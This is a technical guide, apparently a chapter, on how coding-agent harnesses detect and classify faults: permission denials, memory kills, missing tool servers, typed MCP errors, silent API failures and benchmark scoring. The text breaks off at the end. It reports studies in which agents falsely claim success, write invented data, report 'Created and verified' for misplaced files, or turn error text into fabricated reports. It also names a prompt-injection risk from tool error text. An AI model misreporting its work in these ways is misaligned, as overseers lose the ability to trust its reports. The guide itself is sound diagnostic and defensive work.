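The harness checks each tool call against permission rules before executing it, and may ask a person for approval, but the rules don't restrict what an approved command does afterwards. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code in Manual mode asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder the user opened, but an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, but hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, so containing them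 requires isolating the whole Claude Code process.

A wrapper can't treat a denied edit as proof that the file is unchanged, since the agent may have made the same edit through the shell.

### What each fault looks like

| Fault | What happens in the run | What the wrapper can check |
|---|---|---|
| The container does not start | No turn runs or, if the harness is outside the container, every command fails | The number of turns and of successful tool calls |
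| The file system is read-only | Reading works, edits fail | Whether it can create and delete a file in the project |
| The disk is full | Edits and tests fail, perhaps hours into the run | Free space before and after the run |
| Memory runs out | A command dies, or the whole run does | The kernel's and the container's records |
| A tool server is missing | The model has fewer tools than the prompt assumes | The list of tools at the start of the event stream |
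| Nobody can answer a permission request | The harness denies the call or waits | The list of denials in the result |
| The working directory is wrong | Everything appears to work | Whether the expected files changed, by their full paths |

A full disk can also prevent the record of a failed run from being saved. In `agent "fix the test" > result.json`, the shell creates the file before the agent starts, so the file may exist even if none of the result fits on the disk. The wrapper should check that the file contains a complete result, and it should keep its own records on a different disk.

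An agent's file system may be read-only by default. According to OpenAI, `codex exec` runs in a read-only sandbox unless the caller passes an option such as `--sandbox workspace-write`. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a five-trial test of this mode in temporary repositories. Codex received an explicit request to write and tried both file edits and shell commands in every trial. All the write calls failed, and no repository changed. Claude Code, configured without tools, changed nothing in its five trials either.

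The blocked writes were intentional there, because the agents were supposed to review code without editing it. If somebody forgets the option in a job meant to fix code, Codex's event stream should contain the same failed write calls, and a wrapper can look for them. An agent without writing tools makes no write calls that could fail, so the wrapper has to compare the tools listed in the session's opening event with those the task needs.

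Codex also will not start outside a Git repository unless the caller turns this check off. The check catches a scheduled job that starts in a home directory, but not one that starts in the wrong repository.

### Telling a memory kill from a forced timeout

When memory runs out, the Linux kernel picks a process and sends it SIGKILL. The shell then reports 137, the same code as for a forced stop after a time limit. The cause is recorded in three other places:

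- The kernel log names the process that the kernel killed. The line begins "Memory cgroup out of memory" if a container reached its own limit, and "Out of memory" if the whole machine ran out.
- Docker, a widely used container runtime, sets a field named `OOMKilled` in the container's state.
- The container's control group, the kernel feature that enforces its limits, has a file named `memory.events` with a counter, `oom_kill`, of processes killed for lack of memory.

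On a machine where the wrapper can read the kernel log, two commands are usually enough:

```bash
docker inspect --format '{{.State.ExitCode}} {{.State.OOMKilled}}' "$container"
journalctl -k --since "$start_time" | grep -i "killed process"
```

The wrapper has to run the first one before removing the container. Docker removes a container started with `docker run --rm`, along with its state, as soon as it exits.

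`OOMKilled` can be true even when the kernel killed a process in the container other than the agent. The wrapper should therefore compare this flag with the reason the supervisor recorded before sending a signal.

| `OOMKilled` | Supervisor's record | Likely cause of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| true | no timeout | The kernel killed the agent, if the log names its process |
| false | timeout | The supervisor forced the stop |
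| true | timeout | Possibly both: the kernel killed a test process, the agent waited for it, and the time limit expired |
| false | no timeout | Something else sent SIGKILL, or the whole machine ran out of memory and Docker missed it |

In the third case, the times in the kernel log show which came first.

When memory runs out, the kernel tends to kill the process using the most, which is often a compiler or test process started by the agent. The harness then keeps running, so the wrapper doesn't receive exit code 137. The model gets a failed command, perhaps with only the word "Killed" as output, and may start looking for a bug in the code. A harness can detect this by comparing the `oom_kill` counter before and after each command.

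Adding processor cores can make memory problems worse, because many build tools start one job per visible core. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The AI company Z.ai repaired one task by limiting the cores visible to it, so that parallel builds no longer ran out of memory. Z.ai also installed a missing package of process utilities, whose absence had crashed Claude Code. Z.ai reports that its environment repairs alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4 to 57.9 percent.

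### Permission requests that nobody can answer

Claude Code starts non-interactive runs in Manual mode unless the caller chooses another. If a tool call needs approval and no program is set up to answer, Claude Code denies the call and the run continues. The nightly job would then finish without having edited anything.

A more permissive mode may solve only part of the problem. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code writes files without asking, but most shell commands still need a rule that allows them. The nightly agent could fix the rounding error but couldn't run `npm test`, so the job would end with an untested edit unless the caller also allowed that command.

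An application built on the SDK can answer permission requests itself, for example by showing them to a user. Claude Code waits for the application's answer, so a request made during an overnight job may stay open until the time limit. The option `--permission-prompts none` avoids this wait. Claude Code then denies any request that would have needed an answer, unless a hook allows it, and tells the model that nobody can approve it and not to try again. Versions before 2.1.259 reject the option with an error.

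The final result message lists the denied calls in a field named `permission_denials`. A script can check it in a saved event stream:

```bash
jq -e 'select(.type == "result") | .permission_denials == []' events.jsonl
```

The command succeeds only if the last result has an empty list, so it also fails if there is no result at all.

An agent can still complete its task after a denial. For example, it may be refused a web search and then find the answer in the repository. It would be reasonable to fail the job immediately if the harness denied an edit or the test command, and to log other denials. An empty list of denials doesn't show that the agent had every tool it needed, because `--permission-prompts none` also removes any tool that depends on a human reply. The model can't call a missing tool, so no denial is recorded.

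### A configuration error that looked like a weak product

Misread faults can lead to false claims about other people's software. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe nearly publishing such a claim. Their system gives an agent a task and a limited number of attempts, and an independent check decides after each attempt whether the work is done. They ran four providers' CLIs on four tasks, with at most four attempts per task. In the first run, one CLI used up all its attempts on every task, while the other three passed each task on the first attempt.

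The researchers then ran the CLI directly and found two mistakes in their own setup, which cast doubt on what had looked like a clear result about a weak product. They hadn't given the CLI permission to write files, so it denied its own file-writing tools. It still exited successfully, with a message that a tool had needed a permission it couldn't prompt for. It also didn't treat its starting directory as its workspace. Asked for a new file in the folder where it had been started, the CLI put the file in a private scratch folder instead and reported "Created and verified".

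The independent check worked correctly throughout, rejecting the work when it found an unchanged workspace and so preventing a false success. But this kind of check can show only that the work is missing. A weak model, a denied permission or a wrong directory would cause the same rejection. In the published run, all 16 combinations of task and provider passed on the first attempt.

While looking for the cause, Bhardwaj and colleagues found two more faults in their own software. It started one CLI with options that the CLI rejects, and it withheld an environment variable that a CLI needed to load its configuration. In both cases the agent ran and did nothing, and the system's log didn't show why.

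The pattern of results could have been a warning. The tasks were easy enough that three CLIs passed right away, but the fourth failed all of them in exactly the same way. A weak agent would more likely have failed some tasks and passed others. One precaution is to start each configuration with a short run of a trivial task, such as creating a file with a given name, and have the wrapper look for the file at its full path. This would have exposed both mistakes. An ordinary write test by the wrapper would have missed them because the wrapper doesn't run under the agent's permissions.

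### Missing tool servers

An agent that lacks a tool often finds a substitute. If the server for the issue tracker doesn't start, an agent asked to summarise the open tickets might search the code for "TODO" comments and write a plausible summary of those.

The CLIs differ in how they treat a server that doesn't load.

| CLI | Default | How to make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Skips an invalid entry and exits cleanly | The caller checks `mcp_server_errors` in the event stream |
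| Codex | Continues without the server | Mark the server as `required` in the configuration |
| Kiro CLI | Logs a warning and continues | Pass `--require-mcp-startup`, which gives exit code 3 |
| Gemini CLI | No documented exit code for this fault | The caller checks that the tool is available |

Gemini CLI has an exit code for sandbox errors, 44, and the other three don't document one. A caller that receives 44 can try another machine without reading the log. The code probably won't help when a disk fills up inside a working sandbox, because that fault reaches the model as a failed command.

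Continuing after a server fails is a sensible default at a terminal, where a person may need only one of ten configured servers. For unattended jobs, Codex's approach seems best, because the team can specify which servers matter and the run stops only if one of those fails.

These safeguards work only if the configuration is loaded. With `--ignore-user-config`, Codex doesn't read the user's configuration file, so a server marked as required there can't stop the run. Claude Code's `--bare` option, which Anthropic recommends for scripts, skips the servers listed in the project's `.mcp.json`. Anthropic plans to make `--bare` the default for non-interactive runs, so a job that relies on that file could lose its tools after an update even if no server failed. Passing the servers with `--mcp-config` avoids this.

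A server that isn't connected at the start hasn't necessarily failed. Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds by default for servers passed with `--mcp-config`, but it doesn't wait for a remote server whose tool list it has cached. It reports that server as `pending` and connects on the first call. A wrapper that rejects every pending server would stop good runs, so it should also check whether the first call succeeded.

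### How often faults occur in benchmarks

The best measurements of these faults come from benchmarks, where researchers have to decide what to do with broken runs. To study why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues kept only the trials in which the agent passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time. They removed roughly 27 percent of the initial trials because these ended in other errors, such as provider interruptions, authentication errors and sandbox crashes.

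*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 746 failed trials from a benchmark of 20 software projects with time limits of two to ten hours. It excludes 141 of them (19 percent) because the harness or the environment failed before the agent took its first step, and another 79 because the evidence didn't show what had gone wrong. It attributes the remaining 526 failures to the agents.

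The two percentages aren't comparable, since the first is a share of all trials and the second a share of failed ones. The count of 141 may also be too low. A trial in which the disk filled up in the fifth hour has many steps, so the rule for crashes would miss it, and a reviewer would have to recognise the fault from the log. The figures also don't measure how often ordinary jobs break. Benchmark runners start many containers at once and call many providers, which probably causes more faults than a single nightly job would have.

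Counting faults differently can change a score more than switching to a new model does. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 trials, gives 33 wrong answers and loses 27 trials to faults. Its score is 40% if the faults count as failures and about 55% if those trials are excluded.

| Treatment of the 27 faults | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Retry each one once | (40 + 27 × 0.40) / 100 | 50.8% |
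| Exclude them | 40 / 73 | 54.8% |
| Assume that all would have passed | 67 / 100 | 67% |

The second row assumes that a retry has the same chance of each outcome as the first attempt, including a 27 percent chance of another fault. If the runner keeps retrying until every trial ends without a fault, the expected score rises to 54.8 percent, the same as when faulted trials are excluded.

### Excluding, retrying or counting faults

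The case for excluding faults is that a container that never started gives no information about the agent. Counting faults would make a model that ran on a night with many of them look worse than a model that ran the next day. But exclusion assumes that faults are equally likely on easy and hard tasks. If the 27 lost trials came from heavy builds that the agent would have passed only 20 percent of the time, the true score would be about 45 percent, not the 54.8 percent that exclusion gives.

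Excluding cases where a check could not run also means that mislabelling can improve the measured error rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checks in their system with 233 altered files, most of them deliberately damaged, to see how often a check accepted bad work. In 84 cases the check reported that it was unable to run, and those cases were left out of the calculation. The error rate for the rest looked perfect, but 24 checks had been using the "unable to run" code for empty or malformed files, which they were supposed to reject. Jeon's release gate passed builds for a similar reason.

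Their remedy for an empty file is to ask who was responsible for it. If the agent had to produce it, the agent failed. If it belongs to the checker, the checker is broken. The system records each file's owner before the run starts, so nobody can choose the more convenient explanation afterwards.

In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach. They gave agents ten minutes per question about tax, immigration and airline rules, and counted timeouts, unreadable answers and harness errors as wrong. This rule is simple and prevents researchers from excluding failures to improve a score. They published the three counts separately. The open-source models had 378 timeouts, 52 unreadable answers and one harness error, so counting timeouts as wrong affected the scores, but counting harness errors as wrong hardly did. In one harness, a quarter of those models' trials timed out.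 The researchers attribute this more to the models' speed than to their ability, and a slow server could have the same effect.

Timeouts need their own treatment because the agent may have finished the work. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, the runner graded what timed-out agents had left behind, and 11.8 percent of those trials passed. Marking every timeout as a failure would lose these passes, while excluding timeouts as faults would hide many real failures.

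A safety refusal is harder to classify. *ORBIT-Q* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 quantum programming tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 failed two of them because a cybersecurity safeguard stopped the run, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Zhang and Chen counted both as failures because the product hadn't delivered a working program. That choice affects the ranking, since Claude Code passed 9 of the 12 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 10. Excluding the two refusals would give Claude Code 9 of 10, or 90 percent, against 83 percent for Codex, but a fair comparison would also drop those two tasks for Codex.

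Zhang and Chen's rule is right for someone choosing a product, because the user gets no program either way. Someone measuring how well the model writes quantum programs would do better to exclude the refusals. Publishing passes, wrong answers, timeouts and faults as separate numbers can serve both readers.

An exclusion is easier to justify when it applies to every model. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, sampled 32 tasks from a coding benchmark and dropped one for all models because its container couldn't be built. Run errors and timeouts that affected individual models stayed in the denominator. This prevents selective exclusions, though a provider outage can still lower a model's score.

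Retrying gives every agent a full set of trials, and is clearly reasonable if the container failed before the model's first turn. Retrying after a later failure can give the agent an undeserved second chance. In the example above, suppose the agent caused all 27 crashes by loading huge files into memory. Its true score is 40 percent, since a user would experience those crashes too, but repeated retries would raise it to 54.8 percent.

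An agent can cause almost any of these faults. It can fill the disk with logs, start too many processes or delete a program that the harness needs. The symptoms are the same as for an outside fault, so anyone who classifies failures by error message alone will blame the environment for some of the agent's mistakes. A better test is to run a known correct solution under the same limits. If that solution also runs out of memory, the environment is at fault. If it runs well within the limits, the agent's approach probably used too much memory, and the trial should count as a failure. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, they raised limits that were too tight, generally to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and the grading code needed. This margin allows for less efficient solutions, but an agent that exceeds the memory limit can still fail.

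The test is weaker when the agent doesn't know the limits, because a person in its place might have checked them first and chosen a smaller build. Stating the memory and disk limits in the prompt would fix this.

Environment faults can also raise scores. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken environment left the grading code without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted work it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3 to 36.7 percent. A runner that checks only failed trials would have missed this fault.

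## Typed errors from tools, and what the model does with them

A full disk or an expired login often reaches the model as a failed tool call. The harness turns the failure into text or fields, and the model reads the result and decides whether to retry, change the call or write its final message. Information can be lost at each step. The tool may report only that something went wrong, the harness may keep an exception's message but drop its type, and the model may continue as if the call had worked.

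### Protocol errors and results marked `isError`

MCP has two ways to report a failed call. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tools, a *protocol error* means that something is wrong with the request itself, such as a tool name that doesn't exist. The server then returns an error with a number and a message, and no result:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
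 "error": {"code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: refund_ordr"}}
```

A *tool execution error* means that the tool received the request but couldn't do the work, for instance because an API failed or a date was in the past. The server returns an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 4,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": true,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
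                         "text": "Order 5512 has no payment to refund."}]}}
```

The second exchange is a success at the protocol level, so a gateway that counts only protocol errors will miss the failure.

The distinction also affects whether the model learns of the failure. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. They may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to recover from those. An earlier version of the specification was ambiguous about bad input, listing "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that is now final, classifies bad input as a tool execution error, reported with `isError`, because a model that can read the validation message can often fix the argument.

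A tool's author can lose the type of an error without noticing. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the TypeScript SDK, the SDK catches any exception that a tool throws and returns an `isError` result with the exception's message as its text. It does this even for a `ProtocolError`, so the caller doesn't receive that error's numeric code or data field. An author who wants the caller to receive more than the message has to build the result explicitly.

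Some errors, such as a timeout inside an SDK, come from the client rather than the server. A draft of the Model Context Protocol specification assigns no codes to these local errors and warns implementers not to make them look like errors from the other side. If a client stops waiting after 30 seconds, the server may still be working, but reporting the timeout as a server error suggests that the work has stopped.

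### One failed call in three forms

Suppose a customer-service agent calls a tool to refund $40 for order 5512. The tool sends the request to a payment service, which doesn't reply within 30 seconds, so nobody knows yet whether the money has moved.

If a refund tool returns a prose error such as "Error: request failed", the model could reasonably call the tool again, which might pay the refund twice, or tell the customer that the refund failed, which might be false.

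An empty result is worse. Many tools that change something return nothing when they succeed, so the model will probably tell the customer that the refund is on its way. After a failed search, it would probably conclude that there were no matches.

A typed error could look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "The payment service did not reply. The refund may have gone through. Look up order 5512 before trying again."}],
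  "structuredContent": {
    "kind": "timeout",
    "stage": "sent_no_reply",
    "retry": "same_call",
    "side_effects": "possible",
    "cause": "payment service: no reply after 30 s"
  }
}
```

The model can read the text, and the harness can act on the fields without interpreting prose. MCP doesn't define these five fields, so the tool and client developers have to agree on them.

| Field | What it records | Possible values |
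|---|---|---|
| `kind` | The type of failure, from a fixed list | `timeout`, `invalid_argument`, `permission_denied`, `rate_limited` |
| `stage` | How far the call got | `not_sent`, `sent_no_reply`, `rejected`, `partly_done` |
| `retry` | Whether another call could succeed | `same_call`, `changed_call`, `no` |
| `side_effects` | Whether the call may have changed something | `none`, `possible`, `confirmed` |
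| `cause` | The original error from the layer that failed | a code or short message |

An error's `kind` often suggests whether to retry. Adobe, for instance, advises users of its MCP tools to correct the input after a `client_error`, but says retrying with increasing pauses may be appropriate after an `external_error`.

Retries and side effects need separate fields. The payment service's fault is probably temporary, so the same call may well succeed next time, and the customer could then get $80. A harness should therefore check for side effects first:

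```python
def next_step(error):
    if error.side_effects != "none":
        return "check what happened"
    if error.retry == "same_call":
        return "wait, then repeat the call"
    if error.retry == "changed_call":
        return "let the model correct the call"
    return "stop and report the cause"
```

If `side_effects` has no value, the harness also runs a check, which is the safe default. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) points out that such fields are only the server's claims. If a tool that pays refunds reports a timeout with no side effects, the harness should check anyway.

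The `cause` matters because each layer tends to replace the error below it with its own. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that developers often can't reproduce an MCP failure from its symptom alone, because the relevant details may be spread across the host program, the server's launch configuration, the SDK version and the returned data.

RFC 9457, Problem Details, is a standard for typed errors in HTTP APIs. An error response can include a `type` that identifies the kind of problem, a short `title`, the HTTP `status`, a `detail` that explains this occurrence and an `instance` that identifies it. Services can add their own fields. The `type` field serves the same purpose as `kind` above, but the standard has no field for side effects or for how far a request got, and the time to wait before retrying goes in a separate HTTP header, `Retry-After`.

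Mehan notes that under the standard, client programs should not base automatic decisions on the text in `detail`. In an agent, the model can read that text while the harness uses `type`. If a tool receives Problem Details from an API but copies only `detail` into its result, the harness does not get `type`.

### What MCP servers return

To see what errors clients get in practice, Mehan drew 54 repositories from the official list of MCP servers. Fifteen advertised a remote server, and Mehan could reach and initialize ten of those. Mehan then caused harmless failures, mostly by calling nonexistent tools or passing arguments of the wrong type. For each of the 21 failures, Mehan recorded what a program could learn from the typed fields and what else was in the text.

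| What the result reveals | Typed fields only | Fields and text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| A broad response, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs correcting, such as a parameter | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when it is safe to repeat the call | 0 | 0 |

In the three cases that the typed fields missed, the text described a failure but the result wasn't marked as an error. The eight results that suggested a broad response all had the code -32602. Five were for unknown tools and three for invalid arguments, so a program could infer from the code that the request was wrong but not what was wrong with it.

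The text was quite informative, and a capable model may need nothing more to correct a misspelt parameter. But a harness deciding whether to repeat a payment shouldn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. The zeros in the last row are partly due to the method, because Mehan avoided causing timeouts, rate limits and half-finished writes, the failures where that information matters most. But MCP also has no standard field for it. The audit covered only ten servers and one person coded the results, so it doesn't show how common these gaps are.

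Adding a typed cause may not help the model itself. Mehan gave two small local models the same failures with and without a cause code and asked them to choose a response. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 decisions without the code and 39 with it. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters did so in 6 without the code and 5 with it. The result may not apply to larger models. A simple program that looked up the codes chose the preferred response in all 21 cases, but Mehan had designed it for those cases.

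### The same error, delivered differently

A model's response also depends on where the error appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using three kinds of error that each have a correct next action. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the value after an error that names a bad one, and stop and tell the user after a permission denial.

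Their first study used 60 synthetic scenarios with read-only tools. When the error stayed in the tool's result, as it normally does, five of the six main models repeated the call after at most 37 percent of temporary failures. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note in the user's message, those five models almost always took the correct action after temporary and correctable errors.

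The change had a serious drawback for Llama 3.1 8B, which kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. When told not to call any tool again, it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the researchers put the note in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. A second study found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. It stopped correctly in 95 percent of cases with the error in its normal place, 2 percent with the failed call removed, and 100 percent with the call kept and a new message added.

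With the two Llama models excluded, keeping the failed call made almost no difference on average in the synthetic tests. A harness author who tunes error messages for one model should therefore test them again after switching to another. The notes usually also included a sentence of advice, such as that a retry should succeed, so the results mostly measure how well models follow advice rather than how well they diagnose errors.

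In a third study, Woo and colleagues built the notes into an inference engine, the program that runs the model. The engine had to recognise failed calls and infer the kind of error from the text. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the notes raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. The notes had no measurable effect on another benchmark.

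The engine gave correct guidance for only 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9 percent and none for the rest. A client given the exact kind of every fault did better than the engine by another 16.8 and 18.5 points. This is good evidence for a `kind` field, because the tool can often report what failed, while the engine has to infer it. The comparison is imperfect because the client also put its guidance in a different place. Woo and colleagues cite Mehan's finding that typed fields never stated a cause or a repair, which suggests that few clients currently have this information.

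They also tried the notes in a coding agent whose task was to fetch data and write it to a file. When the data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes and in 7 of 12 without them. In the other 5, it wrote a file of invented data. The test was small, with two models and six tasks, but an invented file could pass a check that looks only for the file's existence.

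Notes of this kind have two risks. Advice that a retry should succeed could lead the model to issue a second refund, so Woo and colleagues recommend giving that advice only for calls that are safe to repeat. Moving the tool's error text into a user message may also give the text more authority, which an attacker who controls it could use to plant instructions. A harness could reduce this risk by choosing one of its own sentences based on `kind` and leaving the tool's text in the tool result.

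### Errors that become answers

Sometimes a model that has been told to expect data receives an error instead. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, a model turned lines about a failed request into a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Four of the 22 incidents involved such fabrications, including invented software releases and instructions for repairing the user's operating system. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and argues that the models were writing fluently about whatever text they received, as they had been trained to do.

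A typed error could have prevented the false crisis report, because the script could have checked the result and stopped before calling the next model. In five other incidents, a layer of the system suppressed an error or removed the explanation of its cause, so any alert that arrived contained no usable information.

The fabrications were discovered within hours or days. The failures that went unnoticed longest in Wu's study, for up to 60 days, had other causes, such as a skipped deployment step.

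The study shows that agents can turn errors into content in ordinary use. It covers one system with one human operator, and only failures that were silent for a time, so it can't show how often agents in general do this or what share of errors go unnoticed.

### Calls that change before they run

A tool can do the wrong thing without reporting an error if the call was changed before it reached the tool. The harness packages a shell command and passes it through a wrapper to a shell. The shell parses the text, and the operating system passes the arguments to the target program, which parses them again. Any of these steps can remove a quotation mark or cut off the end of the command.

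Suppose an agent on Windows tries to write the path `C:\\new` to a JSON configuration file. If one step reduces each pair of backslashes to one, the file will contain `C:\new`, and a JSON parser will read `\n` as a line break. The write command succeeds, but the program that later reads the file can't find the folder.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such changes occur. They collected 47,828 shell calls from 261 Claude Code and Codex sessions run on Windows by six developers at one company. To avoid running the commands again, they replaced the program that would execute each one with one that only reported what it received. They counted a call as changed only if the receiver's parser read it differently, since different texts can mean the same command.

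Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0 percent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. In 80.7 percent of the calls with changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error. The researchers measured ten harnesses, and all of them changed some calls. The 12.0 percent figure doesn't apply to shell calls in general, because it comes from Windows and only about a quarter of the calls in the collection were of a type that could change.

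The agent's transcript doesn't show the change because it contains the call the model wrote, not the one that ran. When Yang and colleagues had failures judged from transcripts alone, 95.1 percent were attributed to the model, although the steps between the model and the program had caused more than half. Even a reported error can mislead the model. If one of these steps removes a quotation mark, the shell reports a syntax error, and the model may start rewriting a command that was correct.

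Their repair delivers the command by a route that the faulty step can't alter, such as a file that the shell reads. In their benchmark, this recovered 79.2 percent of the failures with a changed call. If no such route exists, the harness refuses the call and reports to the model what was not executed and why. This refusal is easy to report as a typed error because nothing has run, so there can be no side effects.

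### When the harness withholds a result

An API can also ignore part of a correctly delivered request and return a plausible answer with HTTP 200. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports tests of 15 public research APIs using requests with likely mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven of the APIs silently mishandled at least one request. In the worst case, the returned count was 691 times too large.

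In the main experiment, agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, and the server was set to misapply a condition in some runs. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of the runs with a fault.

A harness can detect many of these faults without knowing the right answer. If *N* is the number of matching records, then for any conditions *A* and *B*:

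*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a catalogue has 150 human samples, of which 60 are from the liver. A correct server returns 150 for all human samples, 60 for human liver samples and 90 for the other human samples. If the server ignores the liver condition, all three queries return 150, and the last two counts don't add up to the first.

When an early version of this check warned agents about a value, they still reported it 64.4 percent of the time. They had often noticed the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

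| What the harness does | Wrong answers when there is a fault | Correct answers when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warns the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warns and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Giving models permission not to answer is easy to add and clearly helps, but how much it helps depends on the model. With permission, wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 percent across the seven models. When the harness withheld the value, wrong answers did not exceed 4 percent for any model.

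Dip and colleagues' harness repeats a call once if the result fails a check. If the second result also fails, the harness estimates how often the check raises false alarms. It withholds the value if the estimate is at most 1 percent and otherwise only warns. For a check learned from examples, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of good results on which the check held, so withholding requires at least 98 good results. The harness treats a check that follows from logic, like the count above, as having no false alarms. No learned check met the threshold in the experiments, so the harness withheld values only when results failed logical checks.

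Withholding prevents wrong answers mainly by giving none. If a quarter of 100 tasks had a fault, the published rates imply the following results:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Withholding | 65 | 2 | 33 |

Here the harness avoids about 20 wrong answers but loses three right ones. It lost more right answers on six kinds of fault that the researchers designed after finishing the method. Across 216 tasks with these faults, withholding answers reduced wrong ones from 132 to 53 and right ones from 84 to 41. One of these faults made the check fail in all 36 of its tasks, although the reported count was correct in 27 of them.

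A check can raise a false alarm even when the API is working correctly. If a record has no tissue listed, some databases count it as neither liver nor not liver, so the two counts will add up to less than the total. The totals can also change if somebody adds a record between queries. A team should test a check on its own data before letting it block anything.

Leaving the decision to the model doesn't avoid false alarms. Three GPT-5.6 models answered 92.1 percent of the fault-free tasks correctly without a check, but only 71.8 percent when the harness used warnings and 20.4 percent when they had to run the check themselves. They answered 98.1 percent correctly when the harness used withholding. The researchers couldn't release the logs of these runs, so outsiders can't determine why the models did worse with warnings.

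The harness also has to hide the suspect value from the model. When one version left the value visible but refused to accept it as the answer, some of the open models kept trying other queries until one passed. Wrong answers reached 24.8 percent for one open model and 36.1 percent for one of the GPT-5.6 models. Automatic repair was even riskier. When the harness tried to calculate the right count another way, it marked 49 wrong counts as verified in the test with new faults.

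Sometimes it is enough to reject any parameter that the API doesn't list. When agents used real APIs with one filter misnamed in the documentation, this check alone reduced wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.0 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for the full method. An API that rejected unlisted parameters itself would turn a silent failure into an ordinary error, which the agent could read and correct.

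Blocking a value that fails a check makes most sense when the check is reliable and another program will use the value without a person reading it, as with a count in a financial report. In exploratory work, such as a search for the causes of a bug, an uncertain result may still be useful, so it's better to pass it on with a warning and explicitly tell the model that it may say the answer is unknown. The harness should report a withheld value as a typed error and keep the value in the run's record, where a person who suspects a false alarm can find it.

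## Agents' claims of completion compared with checked results

An agent can be wrong about whether it finished a task even when every tool call returned correct data, the loop ended normally and the process exited with 0. The loop usually ends because the model has judged the work done, and its final message reports the same judgement. If a wrapper forwards that message as its status, the exit code, run status and statement of success agree because all three depend on that one judgement.

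A structured answer, such as one requested with Codex's `--output-schema` option, depends on the same judgement, because the model fills in the fields.

### How often failed runs end with a claim of success

In Advani's study, a false success is always a false claim by the agent, so a wrapper that returns exit code 0 for a killed run doesn't count as one.

Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecommunications company. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so the agent's wording can't affect the grade. Of 9,876 published runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "unable", which gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Manual labels agreed with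 this sorting for 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld, runs with an explicit status | 1,879 | 75.8% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the system's state, which may explain why false claims are so rare there. But this is the only such setting in the study, and it has only 15 false successes, so another difference between the tasks could be responsible.

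The 75.8 percent figure for AppWorld comes from a few fairly old systems, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder in two agent designs that sometimes write `fail` when they finish. Advani excluded 3,120 runs that ended without writing any status. The figure is therefore not the rate for AppWorld failures in general, and it is weak evidence about current models.

This number is the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success. The share of success claims that were false is a different measure, and it depends on how many runs succeed. In tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded. If all of them ended with a claim of completion, only 7 percent of such claims (616 of 8,762) were false, even though agents claimed success in more than a third of the failed runs.

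### How much a claim of completion is worth

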